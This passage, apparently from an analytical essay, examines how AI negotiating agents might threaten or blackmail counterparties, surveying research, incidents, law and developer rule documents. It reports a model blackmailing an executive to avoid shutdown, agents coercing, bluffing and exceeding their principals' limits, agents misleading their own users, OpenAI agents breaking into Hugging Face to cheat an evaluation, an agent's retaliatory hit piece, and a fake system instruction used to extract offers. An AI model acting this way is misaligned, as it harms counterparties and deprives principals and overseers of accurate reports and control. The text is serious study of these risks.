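For an AI negotiator, the scenario suggests that people may care more about whether the principal has a good claim than about why the agent pressed it. That would favour message A even if the agent picked it only because it was likely to frighten the contractor. The scenario doesn't support an agent that comes up with message D on its own, because the bank had approved both of Brian's options in advance. The experiment also didn't test the opposite case, in which a spiteful homeowner uses an agent that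 has nothing against the contractor.

People might trust software more than Brian in the same job. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered AI either for enforcing moral standards or for making moral decisions. Those asked about enforcement were more willing to accept it, and 35% of them mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about decisions. But removing Brian's jealousy doesn't remove his employer's motives. A lender could tell its software to foreclose for a bad reason, and the borrower might see no sign of malice to alert them.

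### Later research

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the blackmail experiment, and Robinson's 2013 chapter reports the same study. This matters because the sample was small and American, with an average age of 25, and because each theory's score depends on a handful of stories. Participants also judged only threats sent by humans. They said whether the threats deserved criminal liability, not whether they were morally wrong, so someone who thought the banker behaved disgracefully could still answer -3.

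Salerno and Slepian (2022) found that people reveal others' secrets as punishment when they find the secrets morally outrageous. This fits Berman's suspicion of people who offer to sell their silence. Green and Kugler (2010), in *Community Perceptions of Theft Seriousness*, questioned whether the law should merge blackmail and extortion with other forms of theft, as the Model Penal Code largely does. The Code could therefore match public opinion on which threats to punish but not on how serious they are.

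People don't seem to be offended merely by someone having the stronger position. *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,025 Americans. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch, and one of them must climb down into the mud to fetch both. Across such stories, participants thought it more appropriate for the person with less to lose to refuse the unpleasant job or to ask the other to do it. This may help explain why people tolerate hard bargaining. But neither man in the story threatens the other, and Sam's advantage comes from the situation they share rather than from a secret he could expose.

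There also seems to be no study of how people judge a lawful threat that a hired or artificial agent sends for someone else. The nearest evidence is about a crime. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money for its user. Participants rated how much the AI and the user were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

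| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money, with no method specified | 50 | 74 |

If people judge threats the same way, they would put most of the blame on the homeowner for ordering message D. If she had asked the agent only to recover her money, they would blame it more but would still blame her somewhat. But the experiment involved hacking, which is wrong whoever does it, so it can't show whether people would blame an AI agent for threatening something its principal may lawfully do. When Carro and Lagnado added to the story a developer who had neglected safety testing, participants judged the user less harshly but hardly changed their view of the AI.

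In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured punishment with real money. Participants solved puzzles and then chose whether a stranger's pay would depend on their own answers or on those of a delegate, which was either another participant or an algorithm of similar accuracy. The stranger could then reduce the chooser's pay. When the outcome was bad, people who had relied on the algorithm were punished less than those who had relied on a person. If the same is true of threats, a homeowner might face less anger for one sent by her AI agent than for one sent by her lawyer. But the result may not carry over, because the delegates' wrong answers were mistakes, whereas an agent would send message D on purpose.

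The evidence on blame is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which they blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human one when both made mistakes.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to pressure from a machine, rather than whether they approve of it. It compares AI and human calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on consumer loans. The AI callers were much less effective at getting borrowers to pay. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. They may have felt less obliged to keep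 a promise made to a machine, or may have doubted that the lender would follow through if it hadn't bothered to have a person call. The AI calls predate the current generation of models, which may be more persuasive.

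## What AI agents do when they bargain for someone

Message D, which demands $10,000 to keep the contractor's affair from his wife, is mainly a worry if AI agents would send messages like it. No published experiment seems to have given an agent a principal with a good claim, a damaging secret about the counterparty and a free choice of what to say. But researchers have told agents to threaten each other, watched agents bargain for simulated customers, and let agents trade real people's belongings on their behalf.

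How to interpret these studies depends on whether an agent chose to threaten or followed an instruction, and on what counts as a threat. An agent that opens with a low offer and concedes slowly is bargaining hard, but the worst the other side faces is losing the deal. Most of the evidence is about this kind of tough bargaining rather than threats to harm someone.

Researchers tested language software on bargaining games long before anyone relied on it to bargain. In Deal or No Deal (2017), two players divide books, hats and balls, and in NegotiationArena (2024), language models haggle over a price or split $100. Agents in these games usually bargained for themselves. *LLM Rationalis?* later compared people with four leading models, partly in scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models made extreme offers and aimed for fixed points regardless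 of their leverage. Such an agent would press the homeowner's claim equally hard whether her evidence was good or bad.

The best-known tests of AI blackmail examine whether models will threaten people for their own ends. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4, made by the AI company Anthropic, blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward never do so in this test, though this may be partly because they recognize a famous scenario. Either way, the test is weak evidence about AI negotiators, because a negotiator's threats would serve the person it represents.

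### Agents told to threaten

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on threats between agents. The researchers told one agent to get its way with another by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could disrupt the other agent's work or raise the risk of financial or reputational harm to a named person in the story. The other agent could see the effects, which made the threats credible.

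The task closest to the contractor case is scheduling, in which two agents arrange a meeting for their users. When the first agent's only instruction was to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Each of the other three instructions raised that share considerably.

| Instruction | Preferred slot | Another slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.8% | 34.9% |
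| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% |

Coercion nearly always succeeded or failed completely. Most of the failures came when the other agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the coercive agent turned down, so neither user got a meeting. The coercion runs allowed only eight messages in total instead of twelve, so some of the failures might have become deals with more messages.

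In three other tasks, the target was a reviewer with good grounds to reject a request. One reviewer checked a proposal against privacy rules, another checked code with a security flaw, and another compared a research report with the plan its authors had registered. Telling an agent to coerce the reviewer raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. Even that may overstate the effect of coercion, because a coercive agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

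Agents made a conditional threat in 54% of the coercion runs on these review tasks. In 65% they used a tool to impose a penalty, sometimes without waiting for an answer. The threats probably achieved little. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, yet each won approval in 18%. Reviewers approved 943 requests after a threat, nearly always in their first reply or after the agent had also argued its case. When reviewers mentioned a threat while approving a request, they never gave it as the reason.

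Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have produced this result, or that they may have let a reviewer give in without appearing to. The conversation records aren't enough to tell which is right. A reviewing agent has much less to lose than the contractor, whose marriage is at stake in message D, so threats that fail against software could still work on him.

Some models followed the instruction far more often than others. Kimi K2.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 made threats in nearly every review run, and in most of those runs they used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs on these tasks. Across all the tasks, including scheduling, it made threats in 4 of 2,240 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221. Those threats were to file a bad review or report about the other agent. A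 homeowner who ordered message D might therefore get it from one model and a refusal from another.

### Agents that choose for themselves

An agent may look for ways to apply pressure even when nobody tells it to threaten. Liu (2026) tested this in *Faithful Delegates?* as part of SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 invented disputes and sales in which an agent represents a customer, tenant, seller or similar principal. Seventeen publicly downloadable models took part in 1,435 of them. The counterparty followed a script, so every model faced the same opponent.

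In some of the scenarios, an institution such as an insurer or a hospital billing office stonewalls by saying that its offer is final and that there is nobody else to appeal to, when there is. Agents escalated in 56% of these episodes. The rate ranged from 7% for the smallest model to 75% for the most persistent. Escalating was on the agents' list of permitted actions, and the script was written so that it led to a better offer.

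Liu counts escalation as diligence, one of the duties an agent owes its principal. That seems right, because asking for a supervisor is not a threat, and a customer falsely told by a refund desk that there is no appeal would want an agent to try anyway. The 56% figure therefore measures how often agents persisted against an obstructive institution, and doesn't directly measure how often they would threaten one.

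One exchange that Liu quotes does contain a threat. An internet provider had offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent, which ran on Google's Gemma 4, replied that she would settle for $165, but would have to file a formal complaint with the state if they couldn't agree on at least $145. Liu includes the message as a blunder because it revealed the lowest sum the customer would accept, and the provider paid $145.

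The message is much like message B, the threat to report the contractor's work to the licensing board. The complaint would concern the same bill as the demand, so the threat has a nexus. But if the customer never meant to complain, the agent was bluffing on her behalf, as in message E. The idea of a complaint may have come from the agent's briefing rather than its own reasoning. The benchmark doesn't count threats, and one example isn't enough to show how common they are.

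The benchmark gives better evidence on whether agents stay within their instructions. Each principal set a limit on what the agent could accept, and sometimes a range in which it had to ask first. Depending on the model, agents accepted terms in that range without asking, or shared a protected document without permission, in 2% to 23% of episodes. Overall, 48% of the agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models were mostly small or medium-sized, and Liu had them answer with little or no reasoning first, so the best commercial models would probably do better. Still, a homeowner who tells her agent to check with her before making any threat can't assume that it will.

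Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that could consult a user while bargaining with agents that had only written instructions. They ran seven bargaining games 11,200 times with eight models, using another model to play the user. Agents that could consult the user earned 13.7% more on average. They usually made smaller concessions, and in several games they also opened with more aggressive offers.

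Agents were also less honest when they bargained for a user. In one run, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterparty that it was non-negotiable. Without being told to, agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs with a user, compared with 2.9% without one. The share of agents that misled or improperly pressured the counterparty in other ways, or proposed terms outside the game, was also higher with a user, at 5.5% compared with 2.6%. For example, one threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none. Like message E, this was a bluff about a lawful act, though finding another buyer is far milder than suing someone.

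Agents also misled their own users in about 14% of runs. One agent pushed its user to accept a deal by saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. A homeowner who approves each message could be relying on a false report of what the contractor said.

Much of the bad behaviour remained even without encouragement, when the user replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", though the extra earnings disappeared. Misbehaviour also had almost no correlation with earnings, so the agents don't seem to have been sacrificing honesty for profit. Pan and colleagues can't fully explain the effect. Agents with a user had to ask about preferences that the other agents found in their instructions, so the user's presence wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

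These rates are fairly low, and Claude Sonnet 5 earned barely more with a user than without one. But the results are evidence against the idea that an agent will behave better just because its principal is present.

### Whether toughness pays

An agent that holds out for more may get a better price or no deal at all. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports both effects in a tournament between AI agents. The researchers recruited 253 people to write instructions for the agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old OpenAI model. Each agent bargained with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The 2025 draft covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published study covers over 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

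Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth. Warm agents reached deals more often than cold ones but got less from those deals, while dominant agents got more. In the lease and job negotiations, which involved several issues, warm agents still did better overall because they avoided so many failed talks.

Other agents routinely walked away from the tournament's most ruthless entrant, whose author had told it that only winning mattered. An agent called Therapist 2.0 did well by building rapport and then using what it learned to get as much as it could from the deal. Its warmth was a tactic, so the results don't show that considerate agents win. As in the scheduling experiment, deception worked well against software. Another successful agent tricked its opponents into listing their best and final offers by sending what looked like a system instruction.

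Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested instructions in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for them without further consultation. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions to compare models and instructions.

Some employees wanted a friendly negotiator, while others wanted one that would haggle hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. The choice of model mattered more. Across the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item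 for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12.

In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic ran a book exchange across six of its offices. Each participant brought a book and had a short chat with Claude about their tastes, and an agent then tried to find them a book they would enjoy. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

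The results of the tournament and the two markets conflict less than they seem to. In the tournament, an instruction could make an agent so unpleasant that others refused to deal with it. The participants in Anthropic's Project Deal were colleagues trading inexpensive things, and a wish to "negotiate hard" is much milder than an order to be ruthless. A market also offers other buyers and sellers, so one failed negotiation does little damage. Instructions could still affect how agents behaved in Project Deal, where one enthusiastically followed its instruction to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

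Liu's benchmark includes an even tougher negotiator, a simple program that never concedes. The scripted counterparty walked away from it in 97% of scenarios. The program still achieved the right result in 13% of scenarios, mostly where no acceptable deal was possible, so walking away was correct.

The tournament and the markets measured style and firmness, so they don't show whether threats work. The homeowner is also in a different position from someone selling a chair, who can look for another buyer. If the contractor walks away, he keeps the $2,400, and no one else owes it to her. An impasse therefore hurts her more than him unless she is willing to sue. This gives her a reason to mention the lawsuit, as message A does, and to have her agent do so politely.

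### When an agent receives a threat

The contractor may have an agent of his own, and the experiments by Smith and colleagues suggest that it could be hard to sway with threats. When a reviewing agent rejected a request after a threat, it identified the coercion 80% of the time and said in 77% of cases that the threat had no bearing on its decision. It usually decided on the merits even when doing so put the named person at risk.

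That is good conduct for a reviewer, whose job is to apply a policy, but it could be bad conduct for an agent representing the contractor. If he owes $2,400 and the homeowner has good evidence, her threat to sue is a reason to pay, and an agent that treats every threat as irrelevant pressure could get him sued. He might want his agent to refuse the demand in message D, but he would surely want to hear about the threat before it answered.

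Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make refusing a threat less harmful without changing the agent's chance of giving in. Suppose a business tells its agent to treat a rival burning $100 of its own money as exactly as bad as the rival spending $100 on advertisements that attack the business. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead of running the advertisements. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the business loses nothing. Preventing the burning is called a surrogate goal because it draws threats away from what the principal cares about.

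This only works if the agent responds to both threats in the same way, and if the rival believes that it will. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with an ordinary threat and a money-burning version of it, and tried to get models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation to treat the two alike. Explaining the idea to a model worked much less well than training the model on examples. A three-step procedure worked about as well as training and had fewer side effects. One copy of the model detected the money-burning threat, another translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third responded without seeing the original.

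In preliminary tests, the researchers also found that some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. A pointless threat in this study might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. The researchers had to add instructions to get more sensible behaviour before they could test anything else. Newer models may not need these instructions, but an agent that gives in to pointless threats would be an easy target.

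Surrogate goals suit threats meant only to put pressure on the target. They don't suit message A, because the homeowner would sue to recover her money and would gain nothing by burning some instead. They fit message D better in principle, but the sender has to lose as much by carrying out the substitute as by carrying out the original threat. The sender would lose almost nothing by telling the contractor's wife, so his agent would have to treat burning a few cents as being as bad as exposing his affair.

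A more ordinary danger is that an agent gives the other side new leverage. In Liu's benchmark, the counterparty sometimes used a pretext to ask for private information, such as the last four digits of a customer's social security number, or tried to find out the principal's limit. Agents disclosed what it wanted in 2% to 56% of these episodes, depending on the model. So an agent that threatens to reveal a contractor's secrets on a homeowner's behalf might also tell the contractor some of the homeowner's secrets.

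### Asking a machine to do it

People may also ask an agent to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw a die roll and could earn more by reporting a higher number than it showed. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves.

In other versions, a machine reported for them. Most participants who had to give it explicit rules stayed honest. Others only had to set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, so they could get the machine to lie without telling it to. More than 84% of them cheated at least to some extent.

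The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. People did not always ask a machine to cheat more often than they asked a human, but the models were far more likely than human agents to carry out a completely dishonest instruction. Adding an explicit prohibition to the model's instructions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

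The die study involved lying rather than threats, and its participants played for small sums against nobody in particular. It resembles the contractor case in the form of the instruction. Few people would type "threaten to tell his wife", but many might type "do whatever it takes to get my money back". A homeowner who types the second can benefit from message D without having to think of it. The finding also suggests that human assistants provide a safeguard that software may lack, since some of them would refuse. Claude's refusals in the coercion experiment show that models can provide it too, but Gemini, Grok and Kimi mostly did as the researchers asked.

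### Three cases outside the laboratory

In 2025 Matt Rosenberg, a marketing consultant, used Claude to challenge a hospital bill of about $195,000 for care in the last hours of his brother-in-law's life. By his account, which the technology site Tom's Hardware reported, Claude helped him find charges that appeared to break billing rules, such as separate fees for parts of a procedure that the hospital had already billed as a whole. He then sent a letter, drafted with Claude's help, that warned of possible legal action and bad publicity. The hospital eventually accepted $33,000.

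A person made the decisions in this case, and the letter's threats concerned the bill he was disputing. The letter resembles message A, plus a threat of the kind of publicity that American courts accept when a customer has a real complaint. Few families could have paid an expert to go through the bill line by line. Hospitals often settle for less than they first charge, so it is impossible to say how much of the reduction came from the pressure and how much from the errors.

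The next case involved less human control. OpenClaw is free software that lets an AI agent act through a person's email and other accounts. In early 2026, a user wrote on X that his OpenClaw agent had accidentally started a fight with the insurer Lemonade. The agent had misread one of his replies and sent the company a combative email about a claim. According to the user, Lemonade then began to reinvestigate the claim instead of rejecting it outright.

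He was pleased with the result, but he had not decided to confront the insurer. If the email had threatened to report the insurer to a regulator, it would have committed him to a position he had never considered. His account is the only source for what happened, and the insurer may have responded to a new argument rather than to the tone.

In the third case, an agent attacked someone without first making a conditional threat. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent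 later posted an apology.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and said he had not told it to write the attack. But the personality description he gave it encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not back down. He made an act like this more likely without choosing it, and the homeowner who tells her agent to use whatever works does the same.

Publishing first is a poor way to extract anything, because the target can no longer prevent the harm. But the agent could easily have turned the post into a threat by sending Shambaugh a draft and offering to withhold it if he accepted the code. He had little to hide, but he pointed out that someone else in his position might have more. Katz's idea of retaliation fits the attack well, since the agent's only apparent reason for writing about Shambaugh was that he had refused the code.

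## Who answers for an AI agent's threat, and what rules it could follow

If the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had threatened him first, it would have been hard to find a person who had decided to make the threat. The contractor could face the same difficulty if the homeowner asked her agent only to recover her $2,400 and, without being told to, it sent message D, which demands $10,000 to keep his affair from his wife. She would not have intended to blackmail anyone. Blackmail offences depend on what someone intended or believed, and a court probably wouldn't find either state of mind in the software.

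### When the agent chooses the threat

A homeowner who tells an AI agent to send message D has no defence just because software sent it. She intended the threat, and the agent only delivered it. The case is harder when her instruction was innocent or vague.

Under the American federal law on threats to reputation, a prosecutor must prove an "intent to extort", so the homeowner is protected if she didn't know about the message. England's Theft Act excuses only a sender who believes that the demand is justified and the threat proper. Read literally, this would make even message A, the threat to sue, unwarranted if the agent sent it without asking her, because nobody would hold those beliefs. But the offence also requires a person to make the demand in order to gain something or cause a loss. She would probably be innocent in England too, because someone who doesn't know about a message has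 arguably not made the demand in it.

A homeowner is in a worse position if she gives her agent a vague instruction such as "do whatever it takes." If the agent has already threatened someone for her, she is being reckless, which in law means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. But recklessness usually falls short of the intention that blackmail requires.

Civil courts have more options, including agency law, which determines when one party's acts bind another. According to a law firm's overview on the legal site Mondaq, courts might apply it by asking whether the person behind an AI agent authorized what it did, whether the other side reasonably believed so, or whether that person approved it afterwards.

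An instruction to recover $2,400 arguably includes permission to write a firm letter, and perhaps to mention a lawsuit, but it is hard to see how it could include permission to demand money for silence about an affair. The contractor may still reasonably believe that the homeowner approved whatever her agent sends. This matters most when he relies on a promise. If he pays the $2,400 because the agent offered him a release, she shouldn't be able to keep the money and then sue him anyway, arguing that the agent had no authority to offer the release.

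A homeowner who learns about message D and keeps the $10,000 adopts the bargain, which is called ratification. The contractor then has a good argument that she must pay him back. Her later approval would not normally make her guilty of the original threat, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind at the time of the act. But taking the money can itself be a crime, because the federal law against demanding money for not informing also forbids receiving it. If the unpaid tax in message C is a federal offence and the homeowner learns of the message before the contractor pays, she breaks that law by accepting his money in exchange for not reporting him.

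Agency law developed for human agents, who are also responsible for their own acts. An assistant who blackmails the contractor can go to prison even if the employer knew nothing. Replacing the assistant with software removes that defendant, so the contractor may seek compensation from the company that built or supplied the agent. The overview on Mondaq mentions product liability, which could apply if a defect or a failure to warn users caused the harm. The company's terms of service may shift the loss to the homeowner, but the contractor never agreed to them, and such terms can't always remove the company's duties to outsiders.

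There is good reason to hold companies responsible for some of these threats. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve without its user noticing. Suppose a company keeps a fifth of everything its agents collect and trains them only to collect more. If they learn to exploit secrets, the company has done more to cause message D than the homeowner has. It can also see patterns across thousands of disputes that she cannot see from her own.

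### Standards that need no guilty mind

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards that don't depend on an AI system's state of mind. Courts could treat a system as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or could ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with software shouldn't reduce the care people owe the public.

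The first of these standards isn't enough for threats, because messages A and D both foreseeably frighten the contractor into paying. To tell them apart, a court would also need an objective version of the claim of right. It could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information would think that the contractor owed the money and that the threat was a proper way to collect it. This wouldn't be a big change, since New York and Tennessee already require the sender's belief to be reasonable.

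The standard of reasonable care is easier to apply to people. A careful homeowner would tell her agent to check with her before threatening anyone. A careful developer would test whether its agents use secrets as leverage, especially since researchers showed in 2025 that leading models could blackmail people. But carelessness usually makes someone liable for damages, not guilty of a crime as serious as blackmail. Ayres and Balkin's approach would therefore do more to compensate the contractor than to punish anyone.

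Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent the threat. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals order them to. They also suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of persons. They worry about "AI henchmen", which would serve a principal loyally without regard for the law. The risk of prison gives a human subordinate a reason to refuse a criminal order, but it doesn't deter software. In the experiment in which people delegated dishonest reports, the models followed fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did, which supports this worry.

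An agent built this way would refuse to send message D almost everywhere. It would have more trouble with messages B and C, because the law on them differs from place to place. For example, the homeowner might live in Tennessee, where she seems to have a defence to a charge over message C, while the contractor has moved to Arizona, where she seems to have none. English law is even harder for an agent to follow, because the legality of a threat depends on what the sender sincerely thinks is proper. The agent could obey the strictest law that might apply, but it would then refuse to send some threats that are lawful where its principal lives.

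A rule to obey the law would also allow threats that are lawful but wrong. Message E, in which the homeowner threatens a lawsuit she has ruled out, is probably legal in most places if she sends it herself. Obeying the law is therefore a sensible minimum for an AI negotiator, but the negotiator needs other rules as well.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A pending American case about a chatbot that helped someone sue could show how courts will treat claims that an AI system intended something, though it doesn't involve a threat by an AI agent. In a complaint filed on March 4, 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. The insurer wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

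The facts come mostly from Nippon Life's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had sued the company over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said the settlement prevented it. She then allegedly showed ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he was gaslighting her. Its answer was allegedly yes, so she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports Nippon Life's claim that ChatGPT helped with at least 44 court filings, one of which cited a case that doesn't exist.

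Two of the three claims depend on knowledge or purpose. For interference with a contract, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Abuse of process means using a legal procedure for an ulterior purpose and in an improper way, and Nippon Life says OpenAI knowingly helped Dela Torre do this. The third claim, practising law without a licence, doesn't raise the question of intention in the same way.

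OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intention that the claims require because it is "not a 'person,' but a tool" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, according to the Swedish business site Realtid (*OpenAI slår ifrån sig*).

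According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, the insurer answers that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and argues that OpenAI showed its own intention in the way it trained the model. Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. It cites Gervais and Nay, who find that AI agents show signs the law associates with intention, such as persisting, adapting and planning without human correction. OpenAI replies that persistence isn't enough, and that the question is whether the AI desired the result.

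Nippon Life has also used OpenAI's own words against it. After a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal and said they had acted in order to cheat an evaluation. Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's legal help and then calls it a machine for predicting words, but a tool can be useful without intending anything. The Hugging Face statement is a bigger problem for OpenAI, because if the company explains its agents' behaviour by their goals, a court may reasonably do the same. However, the agents' having a goal in one test doesn't show that ChatGPT had the goal of breaking Dela Torre's settlement.

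The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled on OpenAI's motion since. It has ruled only on Dela Torre's own requests. In February 2025 it denied her motion to reopen her case, which does not establish that OpenAI was responsible for the motion.

The contractor would have a stronger complaint than Nippon Life in one respect, because no human choice comes between the agent and the harm if the agent sends message D on its own. In Nippon Life's case, Dela Torre decided to file each document. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that the complaint should be against people who misuse ChatGPT. That argument would also be weak if the homeowner had asked only for what the contractor owed her. However, a claim for abuse of process would not help the contractor, because a letter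 that threatens a lawsuit doesn't yet use any legal procedure.

The licensing claim could have the widest effect on AI negotiators. Illinois courts define the practice of law to include nearly all legal advice and any action taken for a client in a legal matter. If that definition covers a company's chatbot, it might also cover an agent that writes message A. People could still write their own demands, but the homeowner would lose the $1 letter that made her claim worth pursuing. The court may not decide whether the definition covers chatbots, because the claim could fail for a reason that has little to do with AI. Kalish notes that Nippon Life relied on a law about unlicensed individuals and not on a 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations to provide legal services.

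### What developers tell their models

Developers can address threats by AI agents before the courts do, since they already write rules for how their models should behave. The two best-known sets of rules differ on how a model should treat people on the other side of a dispute.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. It should give weight to other people's interests, rather than to their instructions. The document gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent that party's interests.

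The principle gives fairly clear answers on messages D and E. An honest agent that knows the homeowner will never sue can't send E, and D is hard to call considerate. The principle still allows Claude to bargain hard, because Claude isn't responsible for defending the contractor's interest in keeping $2,400 that he owes. It is less helpful on message B, the threat to report the defective work to the licensing board, because people disagree about whether a considerate person would send it.

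Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgment rather than give it strict rules. But it accepts that rules make sense when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to threats. An exposed secret can't be hidden again, and an angry principal will have many arguments for why a contractor deserves exposure. So Anthropic's reasoning supports a firm rule against using secrets unrelated to the dispute as threats, even if the model relies on judgment in the rest of the negotiation.

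OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more emphasis on whose instructions count. Its highest-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override, are meant to stop a model from contributing to serious harm or breaking the law. Below that level, models should normally do what developers and users ask. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". This promise would seem to cover a campaign of threats against thousands of people, but it is less clear whether it covers a single threatening message to a contractor.

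OpenAI added two principles for agents to its *Model Spec* in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An agent should stay within a scope of action that the user has agreed to, as a consultant does, and should limit and disclose side effects that are hard to reverse. The *Model Spec* lists sending an email among the acts that need extra care. It also warns about a model that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. An agent that is told to "get my money back" and threatens the contractor's marriage makes the same kind of mistake. OpenAI last updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the main changes listed since September 2025 concern other matters.

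OpenAI's principle about scope protects the homeowner from an agent that makes threats she didn't choose. If she orders message D herself, the contractor's only protection under that approach is the rule against breaking the law. Anthropic's principle applies whether or not she chose the threat, because it concerns how Claude treats the contractor. But OpenAI's is easier to check, since anyone can compare what an agent sent with what its user agreed to. A good rule for AI negotiators would include both principles.

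The two companies also treat inaction differently. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of the highest-level rules conflict, while Anthropic warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Both positions are reasonable here, because an agent should not send a threat if it can't tell whether it would be blackmail, but an agent that refuses to write any demand letter can't help the homeowner recover her $2,400.

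These documents describe what the companies want. Anthropic admits that Claude doesn't always live up to its constitution, though Claude models rarely made threats even when researchers told them to.

### A signed mandate

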